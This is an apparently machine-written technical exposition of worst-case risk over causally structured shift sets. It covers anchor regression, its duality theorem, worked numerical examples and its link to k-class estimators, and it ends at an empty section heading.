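# Causally structured shift sets: worst-case guarantees from anchor regression and from changes to chosen mechanisms

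## What does a guarantee over a set of shifts promise, and where does causal structure enter?

Predictive models are trained on one set of data and applied to another. A hospital may fit a model to last year's patients and use it on next year's, or share it with a hospital in a different city. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, occurs when the new cases come from a different probability distribution than the training data. A model that predicted well in training can then predict badly, often without any visible sign.

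Distributionally robust methods try to handle shifts in advance. The user specifies a set of distributions that might turn up and looks for a predictor that performs acceptably on all of them. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the set. One option is to include every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the training distribution. Another is to build a causal model of how the data arise and include only the distributions that result from changes the model allows.

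*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) recounts a case that shows the appeal of the causal option. Researchers trained a model to predict death among hospitalised pneumonia patients, intending to use it to decide whom to admit. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, which was true in the training data because the hospital tended to send them directly to intensive care. Patients being considered for admission have not yet had that care, so the model dangerously underestimates the risk for those with asthma, even though the biology is the same and only the admission policy differs.

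### Expected loss and worst-case risk

Write $X$ for the predictors, $Y$ for the outcome, $f$ for a prediction rule and $\ell(f(X),Y)$ for the loss on one case, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The expected loss of $f$ under a distribution $P$, also called its risk, is the average loss over cases from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

$P$ is unknown, so the usual practice is to minimise the average loss over the training sample. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that the theorems justifying this practice assume that training and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The theorems give no assurance without that assumption.

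A shift set $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of distributions that a guarantee covers. (Papers also call it an ambiguity, uncertainty or robustness set.) The worst-case risk of $f$ is its largest expected loss on any distribution in $\mathcal{P}$, and the minimax problem is to find the predictor for which that largest value is smallest:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

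Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, state the general problem this way and note that the minimax problem is ordinary training when $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the training distribution. For a linear predictor and squared loss, this is least squares.

A worst-case risk of 0.08 means that the expected loss is at most 0.08 under every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. This guarantee does not bound the loss on individual cases or indicate which distribution will occur, and it no longer applies if the true distribution falls outside $\mathcal{P}$. The inner supremum can also be computed alone, with $f$ held fixed, to stress-test a finished model.

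*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a small medical example. A model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. The order itself is informative because doctors tend to order tests for people who look ill. To illustrate this with made-up numbers, and ignoring age and the test result, suppose that 10 per cent of patients have the disease and that doctors order the test for 80 per cent of them and for 20 per cent of healthy patients. Then 31 per cent of patients with an order have the disease, compared with 3 per cent of patients without one. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors at three testing rates, as the hospital starts testing healthy people more freely.

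| Predicted probability of disease | 20% of healthy patients get the test (training) | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the training data: 31% with an order, 3% without | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.126 |
| Minimax for rates from 20% to 30%: 23% with an order, 3% without | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| Ignores the order: 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Suppose the shift set contains every testing rate for healthy patients from 20 to 30 per cent. If a predictor gives patients with a test order a higher probability of illness than patients without one, its error grows with the rate. The worst case is therefore 30 per cent, and the minimax predictor is the one that fits best at that rate. Compared with the best predictor for the training distribution, its error is a little higher on that distribution and lower by slightly more at 30 per cent.

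If the set extends to 80 per cent, the answer changes. At that rate, doctors test ill and healthy patients equally often, so the order carries no information and no predictor can get below 0.090. Ignoring the order achieves 0.090 at every rate, so it is the minimax choice. But the ordinary fit to the training data does better as long as fewer than about 38 per cent of healthy patients get the test. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how large a change the set admits, and the minimax problem takes the set as given.

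### Sets defined by a radius

A typical choice is a ball around the training distribution $P$,

$$\{Q : D(Q,P) \le \rho\},$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and the radius $\rho$ is the single number that limits the distance. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, name two common measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. A ball of this kind contains only distributions that put their mass where the training distribution already has some. The Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the cost of moving probability mass from one arrangement to the other, also admits cases of a sort that never occurred in training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* is a recent example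 of work on the Wasserstein version: the 2026 paper analyses predictors that minimise the worst-case expected loss within a prescribed radius of the training sample.

A ball is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the subject matter, but it accounts only for the size of a change. In the medical example, raising the testing rate for healthy patients from 20 to 80 per cent moves the distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.75. Raising the share of patients with the disease from 10 to 60 per cent, with testing unchanged, also moves it by about 0.75. A ball wide enough to cover the new testing policy must therefore also cover a sixfold rise in illness, even if no one thinks such a rise is possible. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a ball large enough to cover the shifts that matter may contain shifts that the process behind the data cannot produce, while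 a smaller ball may leave out shifts that matter.

Some methods narrow the ball by assuming covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the predictors can change but the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays fixed. Thams and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when testing policy changes. In the calculation above, the new testing rate lowers the share of ill patients among those with an order from 31 to 10 per cent, but under covariate shift that share would stay constant.

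### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that generates each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For the medical example, with $A$ for age, $Y$ for disease, $O$ for the order and $L$ for the laboratory result, a plausible model is

$$A := f_A(U_A), \quad Y := f_Y(A, U_Y), \quad O := f_O(A, Y, U_O), \quad L := f_L(Y, O, U_L).$$

The symbol $:=$ marks an assignment. It says that nature, or the hospital, produces the left-hand side from the right-hand side and not the other way round. The noise terms $U$ are independent of each other and stand for everything the model leaves out. Each equation is a mechanism, and so is the conditional distribution that it implies. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution:

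$$P(A,Y,O,L) = P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(O \mid A,Y)\,P(L \mid Y,O).$$

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. It may set a variable to a constant or alter its equation less drastically. A shift intervention, for example, adds a quantity to one or more variables, and the effect passes through the remaining equations to everything downstream. A new testing policy is an intervention on $O$ that replaces $P(O \mid A,Y)$ and leaves the other three factors unchanged. The age distribution of the population, the rate of disease at each age, and the way the laboratory's equipment works all stay the same. The probability of disease given an order still changes, because it depends on several mechanisms, including the testing policy.

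Other factorisations of the same joint distribution are also algebraically correct. Thams and colleagues consider $P(Y)\,P(O \mid Y)\,P(L,A \mid O,Y)$ and change only $P(O \mid Y)$. Because the last factor makes age depend on the order, this shift also changes the distribution of patients' ages, although a testing policy cannot make people older. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) turns this observation into a working hypothesis, the sparse mechanism shift, which holds that small real-world changes tend to affect only a few factors of the causal product, whereas many factors of a non-causal product change at once. The hypothesis is plausible for testing policies, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the algebra.

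The causal product also makes plain what a radius does. If $Q$ follows the same causal graph as $P$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is a sum with one term per mechanism,

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_Q\big[D\big(Q(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i) \,\|\, P(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)\big)\big],$$

where $V_i$ runs over the variables and $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the direct causes of $V_i$. The radius is then a common budget for all the mechanisms together. The worst case can spend it on any of them, including $P(L \mid Y,O)$, which depends on blood chemistry and laboratory equipment and which no change of testing policy could alter.

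So far every relevant variable has been recorded. Suppose instead that smoking, which is unrecorded, raises the risk of the disease and also affects the laboratory reading. Smoking is then a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the predictors and the outcome. If the laboratory switches to a test that smoking does not affect, the mechanism for the disease does not change, but the relation between the reading and the disease does, because part of the old relation came from smoking. Christiansen and colleagues state the general rule that an intervention on $X$ leaves the distribution of $Y$ given both $X$ and the hidden variables unchanged, but may change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ alone. Only $X$ is available for prediction.

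### Two families of structured sets

A causal model can shape the shift set in two ways.

The user can name the mechanisms that may change and hold the others fixed. If $\mathbf{W}$ is the group of variables whose mechanisms may change, the set contains the distributions

$$Q(\mathbf{V}) = \prod_{V_i \in \mathbf{W}} Q(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i) \prod_{V_j \notin \mathbf{W}} P(V_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j),$$

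usually with some limit on how far each $Q(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$ may stray from its counterpart in training. Thams and colleagues set the limit on a parameter. In the testing example they add one number to the log-odds of a test for ill patients and another for healthy patients, and they bound both. They need the bound. Without it the worst case for their model is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill one. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, limit the change by the size of the subpopulation it selects, and they compared the two kinds of set on a real diagnostic model. When the whole distribution of patient features could move, the worst case had a substantially different age profile from the data. When only test ordering could move, the ages stayed as they were. A hospital that wants to know about its ordering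 habits would have learned something from the first analysis, but mostly about age.

The other family fixes directions. Here the causal model is linear. With $W$ for the vector of all predictors, the outcome and the hidden variables, it reads

$$W = BW + \varepsilon + v,$$

where $B$ holds the causal coefficients, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $v$ is the shift. A shift set of this family contains the distributions that arise when $v$ points in certain directions and does not exceed a certain strength, the number that limits its size. In anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, the directions come from an anchor: an observed variable, such as the hospital or the date, which nothing else in the model causes and which makes the training data vary. If readings for the same blood sample differ between hospitals because the machines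 have different calibrations, the training data display the direction of that shift, and the set extends it to differences larger than any on record. Its worst-case risk turns out to equal a penalised least-squares criterion, which is why the method is easy to compute.

The two families overlap, since adding a constant to one variable changes one mechanism, but they require different knowledge. To define shifts by mechanism, the analyst must specify which mechanisms can change and have data on their input variables. An anchor and an assumption of linearity are enough to define shifts by direction, and these shifts may affect the outcome and hidden confounders as well as the predictors.

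Neither family has to stay close to the training distribution. Christiansen and colleagues stress that interventions make it possible to find predictors that do well on distributions very far from the training data by any common metric. They require only that the causal model reproduce the training distribution and that its interventions generate the test distributions. The model's other causal claims, such as which variable causes which, may be false.

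### From Haavelmo to bounded shifts

The idea that intervening on one causal equation leaves the others unchanged comes from economics. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo worked out what a small model of the economy implies if the government holds national income at a chosen level. The key step, described in Pearl's *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), was to change the equation for income and keep the equations for consumption and investment. In 1960 Strotz and Wold deleted the equation instead of changing it, and this operation became the "do-operator" of modern causal inference.

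A year after the income example, Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called this property autonomy, a term borrowed from Ragnar Frisch. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. In his example, speed tests of a car on a flat, dry road yield an accurate relation between the position of the pedal and the top speed. That relation breaks down as soon as some working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo proposed measuring a relation's autonomy by the size of the class of possible structures in which it holds, which comes close to a shift set. He argued that logic cannot distinguish an original system of equations from one derived by combining them, and that constructing autonomous relations is "an art" that rests on intuition and factual knowledge.

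The link with worst-case risk is much younger, and for linear models the argument takes a few lines. Let $Y = X^\top\beta + U$, where $\beta$ holds the causal coefficients and $U$ collects the noise and any hidden influences, with mean zero. Let an intervention set the predictors to a fixed vector $x$ without touching $U$. A predictor with coefficients $b$ then has expected squared error

$$\big(x^\top(\beta - b)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}[U^2].$$

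If $b \neq \beta$, some choice of $x$ makes the first term arbitrarily large, whereas if $b = \beta$, the error is $\mathbb{E}[U^2]$ for every $x$. The causal coefficients are therefore the unique minimax solution under arbitrarily strong interventions on the predictors. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the uniqueness result for linear models to Meinshausen. The result requires that the intervention not change $U$. If a shift can act directly on the outcome or on a hidden confounder, the causal coefficients are no longer guaranteed to be minimax.

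A related theorem does not need a full causal model. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) start from a subset of the predictors for which the distribution of $Y$ given the subset is the same in every training task, and let the shift set contain all distributions that preserve this conditional. Predicting from the subset alone is then minimax optimal, for the same reason as in the testing table. The set always includes distributions in which the remaining predictors are pure noise, and on those no predictor can do better than the best one that uses only the subset. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that the training data cannot test whether the conditional stays the same in the new task.

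Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used Haavelmo's insight that causes yield invariance to look for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, which are groups of data gathered under different conditions. For every subset of the predictors, it tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in all environments. It then reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If the tests err at most 5 per cent of the time and no intervention acts on $Y$ itself, the reported variables are all direct causes of $Y$ with probability at least 95 per cent. The method does not require knowing what the interventions were, but it may report few variables or none, for instance when the environments hardly differ. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, suggests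 that inferring causes from invariance had to wait for large and varied data sets in which one can detect invariance.

By then the causal solution was known to have a weakness as a predictor, because it guards against interventions of any size and real ones are seldom that large. A diagnostic model that uses only age has the same risk under every testing policy, but it ignores the test order and the laboratory result. Thams and colleagues call such predictors overly conservative when shifts are limited. Rothenhäusler and colleagues addressed this weakness by bounding the strength of the interventions. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes a spectrum from least squares, which is optimal if nothing changes, to the causal coefficients, which are optimal if the predictors may change without limit. Anchor regression gives predictors in between.

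Both families of structured sets still need a number for the strength of the shift, and they add a claim about which mechanisms can change or in which directions shifts can occur. Is that claim easier to check than a radius?

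## How does anchor regression turn a penalty into a worst-case guarantee?

Anchor regression is least squares with an extra penalty on errors that vary systematically with the anchor. Suppose a model predicts an outcome for patients from several hospitals, with the hospital as anchor. If its predictions are too high on average in one hospital and too low in another, the penalty gives those average errors more weight than the scatter among patients within each hospital. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalised error equals a worst-case risk, and their proof also shows which shifts the guarantee covers.

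### The linear model

The method uses the linear causal model introduced above, with the predictors $X$, the outcome $Y$ and the hidden variables $H$ stacked in one vector $W$. In the training data the shift is the product of a matrix $M$ and the anchor $A$:

$$W = BW + \varepsilon + MA.$$

As before, $B$ holds the causal coefficients and $\varepsilon$ the noise, which has mean zero. The shift matrix $M$ has a row for each variable in $X$, $Y$ and $H$ and a column for each component of the anchor, and each entry is how much that component shifts that variable. If the anchor is a category such as the hospital, $A$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which hospital a patient came from. The analyst observes $X$, $Y$ and $A$ but not $H$, and knows neither $B$ nor $M$. To simplify the formulas, we assume $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero in the training data, which the analyst can arrange by subtracting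 their averages.

Solving for the variables gives

$$W = (I-B)^{-1}(\varepsilon + MA),$$

provided that $I-B$ has an inverse. It always does if the causal graph has no loops. The model also allows feedback, for example between a drug dose and a blood reading, and the formula then describes the equilibrium.

In a shifted distribution, another vector $v$ replaces $MA$, while $B$ and the noise distribution stay the same as in training. If a hospital installs a machine that reads 2 units too high, $v$ has a 2 in the row for that reading and zeros elsewhere.

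### The penalised criterion

A linear predictor $X^\top b$ leaves the residual $Y - X^\top b$. Let $P_A$ stand for the best linear prediction of a quantity from the anchor. When the anchor is the hospital, $P_A(Y - X^\top b)$ is simply the average residual in the patient's hospital, and $(I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)$ is the patient's deviation from that average. Anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((I-P_A)(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big],$$

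where the expectations run over the training distribution and $\gamma \ge 0$ is the strength.

For separate environments, Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the same criterion as

$$\sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\, \mu_e(b)^2.$$

Here $w_e$ is the share of the data in environment $e$, and $\mu_e(b)$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ are the mean and variance of the residual in that environment. Consider two hospitals of equal size and two candidate predictors. The first predictor has a residual variance of 5 within each hospital and mean residuals of $+2$ and $-2$, so its criterion is $5 + 4\gamma$. The second has a residual variance of 9 and mean residuals of $+1$ and $-1$, so its criterion is $9 + \gamma$. The first has the lower criterion at $\gamma = 1$ (9 versus 10), but the second does at $\gamma = 5$ (14 versus 25).

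Three values of $\gamma$ give familiar methods.

At $\gamma = 1$ the two parts add up to the total mean squared error, and the method is ordinary least squares.

At $\gamma = 0$ the regression uses only the variation within hospitals. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that it gives the same coefficients for $X$ as a least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $A$ together.

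As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the fit has to make the residual uncorrelated with the anchor, as in instrumental variables regression. An instrument is a variable that affects $X$ and is linked to $Y$ only through $X$. For example, hospitals might differ in $X$ for reasons unrelated to their patients' health. If hospitals with an average $X$ one unit higher also have an average $Y$ one unit higher, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ must be 1, whatever hidden confounders exist. The usual method, two-stage least squares, predicts $X$ from the instrument and then regresses $Y$ on the predicted values.

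If several coefficient vectors make the residual uncorrelated with the anchor, the limit is the one with the smallest training error. There may also be no such vector. With ten hospitals and four predictors, for instance, usually no choice of coefficients brings every hospital's average error to zero if the hospitals also differ in ways that affect the outcome other than through the predictors. When no such vector exists, the worst-case risk grows without bound as $\gamma$ increases, whichever coefficients the analyst picks.

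### From the criterion to the worst case

The proof begins with the residual. Since $X$ and $Y$ are linear in $\varepsilon + MA$, so is the residual:

$$Y - X^\top b = w^\top(\varepsilon + MA).$$

The vector $w$ depends on $b$ and $B$. Each entry is the change in the residual when something outside the system adds one unit to the corresponding variable.

The anchor has no correlation with the noise, so the part of the residual that it explains is $w^\top MA$, and the rest is $w^\top \varepsilon$. The criterion is therefore

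$$\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top M A)^2].$$

Under a shift $v$ the residual is $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on $v$, so the cross term vanishes and the risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_v[(Y - X^\top b)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2.$$

The first term is the same as in the criterion, and no shift can change it. What remains is to find how large $(w^\top v)^2$ can become. The shift set is

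$$C^\gamma = \big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\big\}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ compares two matrices. It means that for every vector $u$,

$$(u^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top MA)^2].$$

In other words, the shift in any direction is at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times the typical size (the root mean square) of the shifts that the anchor produced in that direction during training. In directions where the anchor produced none, $v$ must be zero. Setting $u = w$ gives the upper bound

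$$(w^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2],$$

whose right-hand side is exactly the penalty. So no shift in the set can push the risk above the criterion.

One shift reaches it. With $K = \gamma M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top$, Londschien's proof takes $v = Kw/\sqrt{w^\top K w}$. This shift belongs to the set, and for it $(w^\top v)^2 = w^\top K w$, which is the penalty again. (If $w^\top K w = 0$, the penalty is zero and $v=0$ will do.) Hence

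$$\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v[(Y-X^\top b)^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[((I-P_A)(Y - X^\top b))^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y - X^\top b))^2\big].$$

This is Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues. Bühlmann describes it as an exact duality, in which the risk on future data from a shifted distribution is a regularised risk on the training data. The theorem holds for every $b$, so it also gives the worst-case risk of a linear model fitted by another method.

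The theorem also extends to random shifts, with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ in place of $vv^\top$. The training distribution then belongs to the family, with $v = MA$, and it lies in the set only if $\gamma \ge 1$. At $\gamma = 1$ the criterion is the ordinary mean squared error. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) points out that least squares therefore has the smallest possible worst-case risk over shifts of the typical size seen in training.

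That typical size is an average, so the guarantee at $\gamma = 1$ may not cover every observed environment. If $\delta_e$ is the shift in environment $e$, the matrix $M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top$ is the weighted average of the products $\delta_e\delta_e^\top$, and *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves the result in this form. The product for a hospital with 5 per cent of the patients has a weight of 0.05, so the hospital's shift is certain to be in the set only when $\gamma \ge 20$. Londschien gives an example in which 90 per cent of the data have shifts of one unit along one predictor and 10 per cent have shifts of three units along another. Covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma \ge 10$, which also makes the set more than three times as wide in the common direction as at $\gamma = 1$.

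The shape of the set depends on how the anchors move several variables together. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare two cases with two predictors and one hidden variable. In one, two anchors act on the first predictor, and one of them also acts on the hidden variable. The set is then a filled ellipse, and as $\gamma$ grows it eventually contains any combination of shifts to those two variables. In the other, a single anchor moves the predictor by one unit and the hidden variable by two. The set is then a line segment on which the hidden variable's shift is always twice the predictor's, so no value of $\gamma$ covers a shift in the predictor alone.

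### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small model. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent standard normal variables:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

One unit of $X$ causes one unit of $Y$, but $X$ also carries information about the hidden confounder $H$, which raises $Y$ separately. For a predictor $bX$ the residual is

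$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor explains the first term only, so the criterion is

$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b = \frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

The coefficient falls from 2 at $\gamma = 0$ towards the causal value of 1.

Now let an outside influence add $t$ to $X$ in place of the anchor's contribution. The risk becomes

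$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + t^2(1-b)^2.$$

By the theorem, the minimiser for a given $\gamma$ has the smallest worst-case risk over all shifts with $|t| \le \sqrt\gamma$. The table gives the risk of four predictors. At $|t| = 1$, each predictor's risk equals its training risk, because the anchor shifts $X$ by $+1$ or $-1$ in training.

| Predictor | Coefficient $b$ | $t = 0$ | $\lvert t\rvert = 1$ (training) | $\lvert t\rvert = 1.8$ | $\lvert t\rvert = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ |
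|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ (anchor partialled out) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 |
| $\gamma = 1$ (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 |
| $\gamma \to \infty$ (instrumental variables) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The least-squares coefficient is 1.67 because a high $X$ in the training data often comes with a high $H$, and a high $H$ means a high $Y$. When a shift raises $X$ and leaves $H$ alone, the least-squares prediction overshoots by two thirds of a unit per unit of shift. The causal coefficient avoids this overshoot, but it doesn't use the information $X$ carries about $H$, so its error is 5 even without a shift.

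Among these four, partialling out is best for shifts below 0.63, least squares between 0.63 and 1.48, $\gamma = 5$ between 1.48 and 3.46, and the causal coefficient beyond that. The guarantee for $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts only up to 2.24, but in this model the predictor beats the causal coefficient until $|t| = \sqrt{2\gamma+2}$. Past that point its risk is only modestly higher than the causal coefficient's for a while. At $|t| = 4$ its risk is 5.33, compared with 10.33 for least squares.

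Protection against shifts raises the error in the training column, by 12 per cent over least squares for $\gamma = 5$ and by 36 per cent for the causal coefficient. The exact choice of $\gamma$ matters less than its rough size. At $|t| = 1.8$ the best coefficient is 1.38, which corresponds to $\gamma = 3.24$, and its risk is 4.24. The risk with $\gamma = 5$ is within 0.05 of that. The hard part is knowing whether the next shift will be nearer to 1 or to 3, which the theorem does not determine.

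### Why the shift matrix can stay unknown

The shift set depends on the unobserved $M$, and the proof also uses $B$ and $H$, but both terms of the criterion involve only $X$, $Y$ and $A$. An analyst can therefore compute the largest risk over the shift set without knowing which shifts it contains.

A second causal model shows how this is possible. Suppose that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are independent hidden variables with standard normal distributions, and that

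$$X = A + H_1 + H_2, \qquad Y = A + 3H_1 + H_2 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $X$ has no effect on $Y$, and the anchor acts on both. The joint distribution of $A$, $X$ and $Y$ is the same as in the worked example, so no amount of data on these three variables could distinguish the two models. The criterion, the coefficients and every number in the table are also the same. In the worked example, the permitted shifts add $t$ to $X$, and $Y$ rises by $t$ because $X$ causes it. Here they add $t$ directly to both $X$ and $Y$. The averages of $X$ and $Y$ rise by $t$ in both models, and the shifts affect the risk only through these averages.

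So the training distribution identifies the worst-case risk, but not which shifts the guarantee covers. If the second model is true and a future shift adds $\sqrt5$ to $X$ alone, the outcome does not move with it, and the predictor with $\gamma = 5$ has a risk of 12.3, almost three times the guaranteed 4.43. The theorem remains correct because that shift lies outside the set, but an analyst who believed the first model would have thought it lay inside.

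The data identify the worst setting of the anchor. Every shift in the set has the form $v = Ma$, where $a$ is an observed or hypothetical value of the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest thinking of such a shift as an intervention that sets the anchor to $a$. Regressing the residual on the anchor gives the direction in which the risk grows fastest. If the anchor consists of outdoor temperature and altitude, for example, the analyst can report which combination of the two would increase the model's risk most, even without knowing how they act on the other variables.

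### Anchors that are not instruments

Instrumental variables regression requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the predictors. Hospitals rarely satisfy this as instruments, because a hospital that measures blood differently probably also treats patients differently and admits different patients. If so, the estimated coefficient is not the causal effect.

The theorem's proof does not require any row of $M$ to be zero, so the anchor may act on the outcome or on hidden variables. The shift set then contains shifts of those variables too. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, stress that anchor regression therefore remains sensible when the main assumptions of instrumental variables fail. The data then no longer identify the causal coefficient, but the method does not require it.

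In the worked example, let the anchor act on the hidden variable and not on $X$ directly:

$$H = A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is still 1. The criterion is now $(1+\gamma)(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1$, and its minimiser is

$$b = \frac{4+3\gamma}{2+\gamma},$$

which rises from 2 towards 3 as $\gamma$ grows. An analyst who took the anchor for an instrument would conclude that the effect of $X$ is 3, which is wrong. As a prediction rule, however, 3 is the right limit. When $H$ moves by one unit, $X$ moves by one and $Y$ by three, so a predictor with coefficient 3 follows the outcome exactly. If $H$ shifts by $\sqrt5$, the true causal coefficient has a risk of 25, against 4.43 for the predictor with $\gamma = 5$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plotted the risks for shifts of a hidden confounder and found that the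 direct causal effect did worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

The analyst does not have to decide which of these situations holds before fitting the model, because the same criterion lowers the coefficient in one case and raises it in the other. The guarantee covers future shifts that act the same way the anchor did.

### An estimator from the 1950s

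Anchor regression turned out to have a long history in econometrics. In the late 1950s Theil and Nagar studied a family called k-class estimators, which have a parameter $\kappa$ and the formula

$$\hat b = \big(\mathbf{X}^\top(I - \kappa(I-\Pi_A))\mathbf{X}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top(I - \kappa(I-\Pi_A))\mathbf{Y}.$$

Bold letters stand for the data, with one row per case, and $\Pi_A$ is the sample version of $P_A$. At $\kappa = 0$ this is least squares and at $\kappa = 1$ two-stage least squares. Anchor regression with strength $\gamma$ is the member with

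$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

so $\gamma = 5$ corresponds to $\kappa = 0.8$. According to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025), Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed their method without knowing of this family. Martin Emil Jakobsen noticed the match, and they thank him for it.

Econometricians used the family to estimate the causal coefficient. Two-stage least squares estimates of it can have a very large or even infinite variance, especially if the instrument barely moves $X$. Pulling the estimate towards least squares adds some bias but reduces the variance. In anchor regression, the same pull helps even with unlimited data, because the causal coefficient is too conservative for shifts of moderate size. *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) describes the standard instrumental variables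 estimator as the robust solution when the shifts have no bound.

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* extends the theorem to predictors that include some of the anchors, which is useful if a variable such as the season will also be available when the model is used. The extension covers any fixed $\kappa$ in $[0, 1)$, but not estimators that choose $\kappa$ from the data, such as limited information maximum likelihood and Fuller's modification of it.

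### Computing the estimate

The computation takes two steps. The first transforms the predictors and the outcome:

$$\tilde{\mathbf X} = (I-\Pi_A)\mathbf X + \sqrt\gamma\,\Pi_A\mathbf X, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf Y} = (I-\Pi_A)\mathbf Y + \sqrt\gamma\,\Pi_A\mathbf Y.$$

The second is an ordinary least-squares regression of $\tilde{\mathbf Y}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf X}$. This works because the two parts of a residual $r$ are orthogonal, so the squared length of $(I-\Pi_A)r + \sqrt\gamma\,\Pi_A r$ is $\|(I-\Pi_A)r\|^2 + \gamma\|\Pi_A r\|^2$, which is the sample version of the criterion.

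When the anchor is the hospital, the transformation stretches the differences between hospital averages and leaves differences within hospitals unchanged. Suppose $\gamma = 4$ and a hospital's average blood reading is 3 units above the overall average. A patient there who is 1 unit above the hospital's average has a centred reading of 4, which the transformation changes to $1 + \sqrt{4} \times 3 = 7$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the result as artificially perturbed data, to which one then applies least squares. If there are more predictors than cases, lasso regression can replace least squares. It adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero.

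The p-values and confidence intervals that regression software prints for the transformed data are not valid, because the usual formulas ignore the hidden confounding. Londschien proves that in large samples the estimate is still approximately normally distributed around the population coefficient, if the variables have finite fourth moments and the solution is unique.

The analyst needs the anchor only for fitting. Bühlmann and Ćevid note that the anchor is typically missing from the test data, and the fitted predictor $X^\top b$ does not use it. A hospital outside the training data can therefore apply the model unchanged.

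### What the theorem assumes

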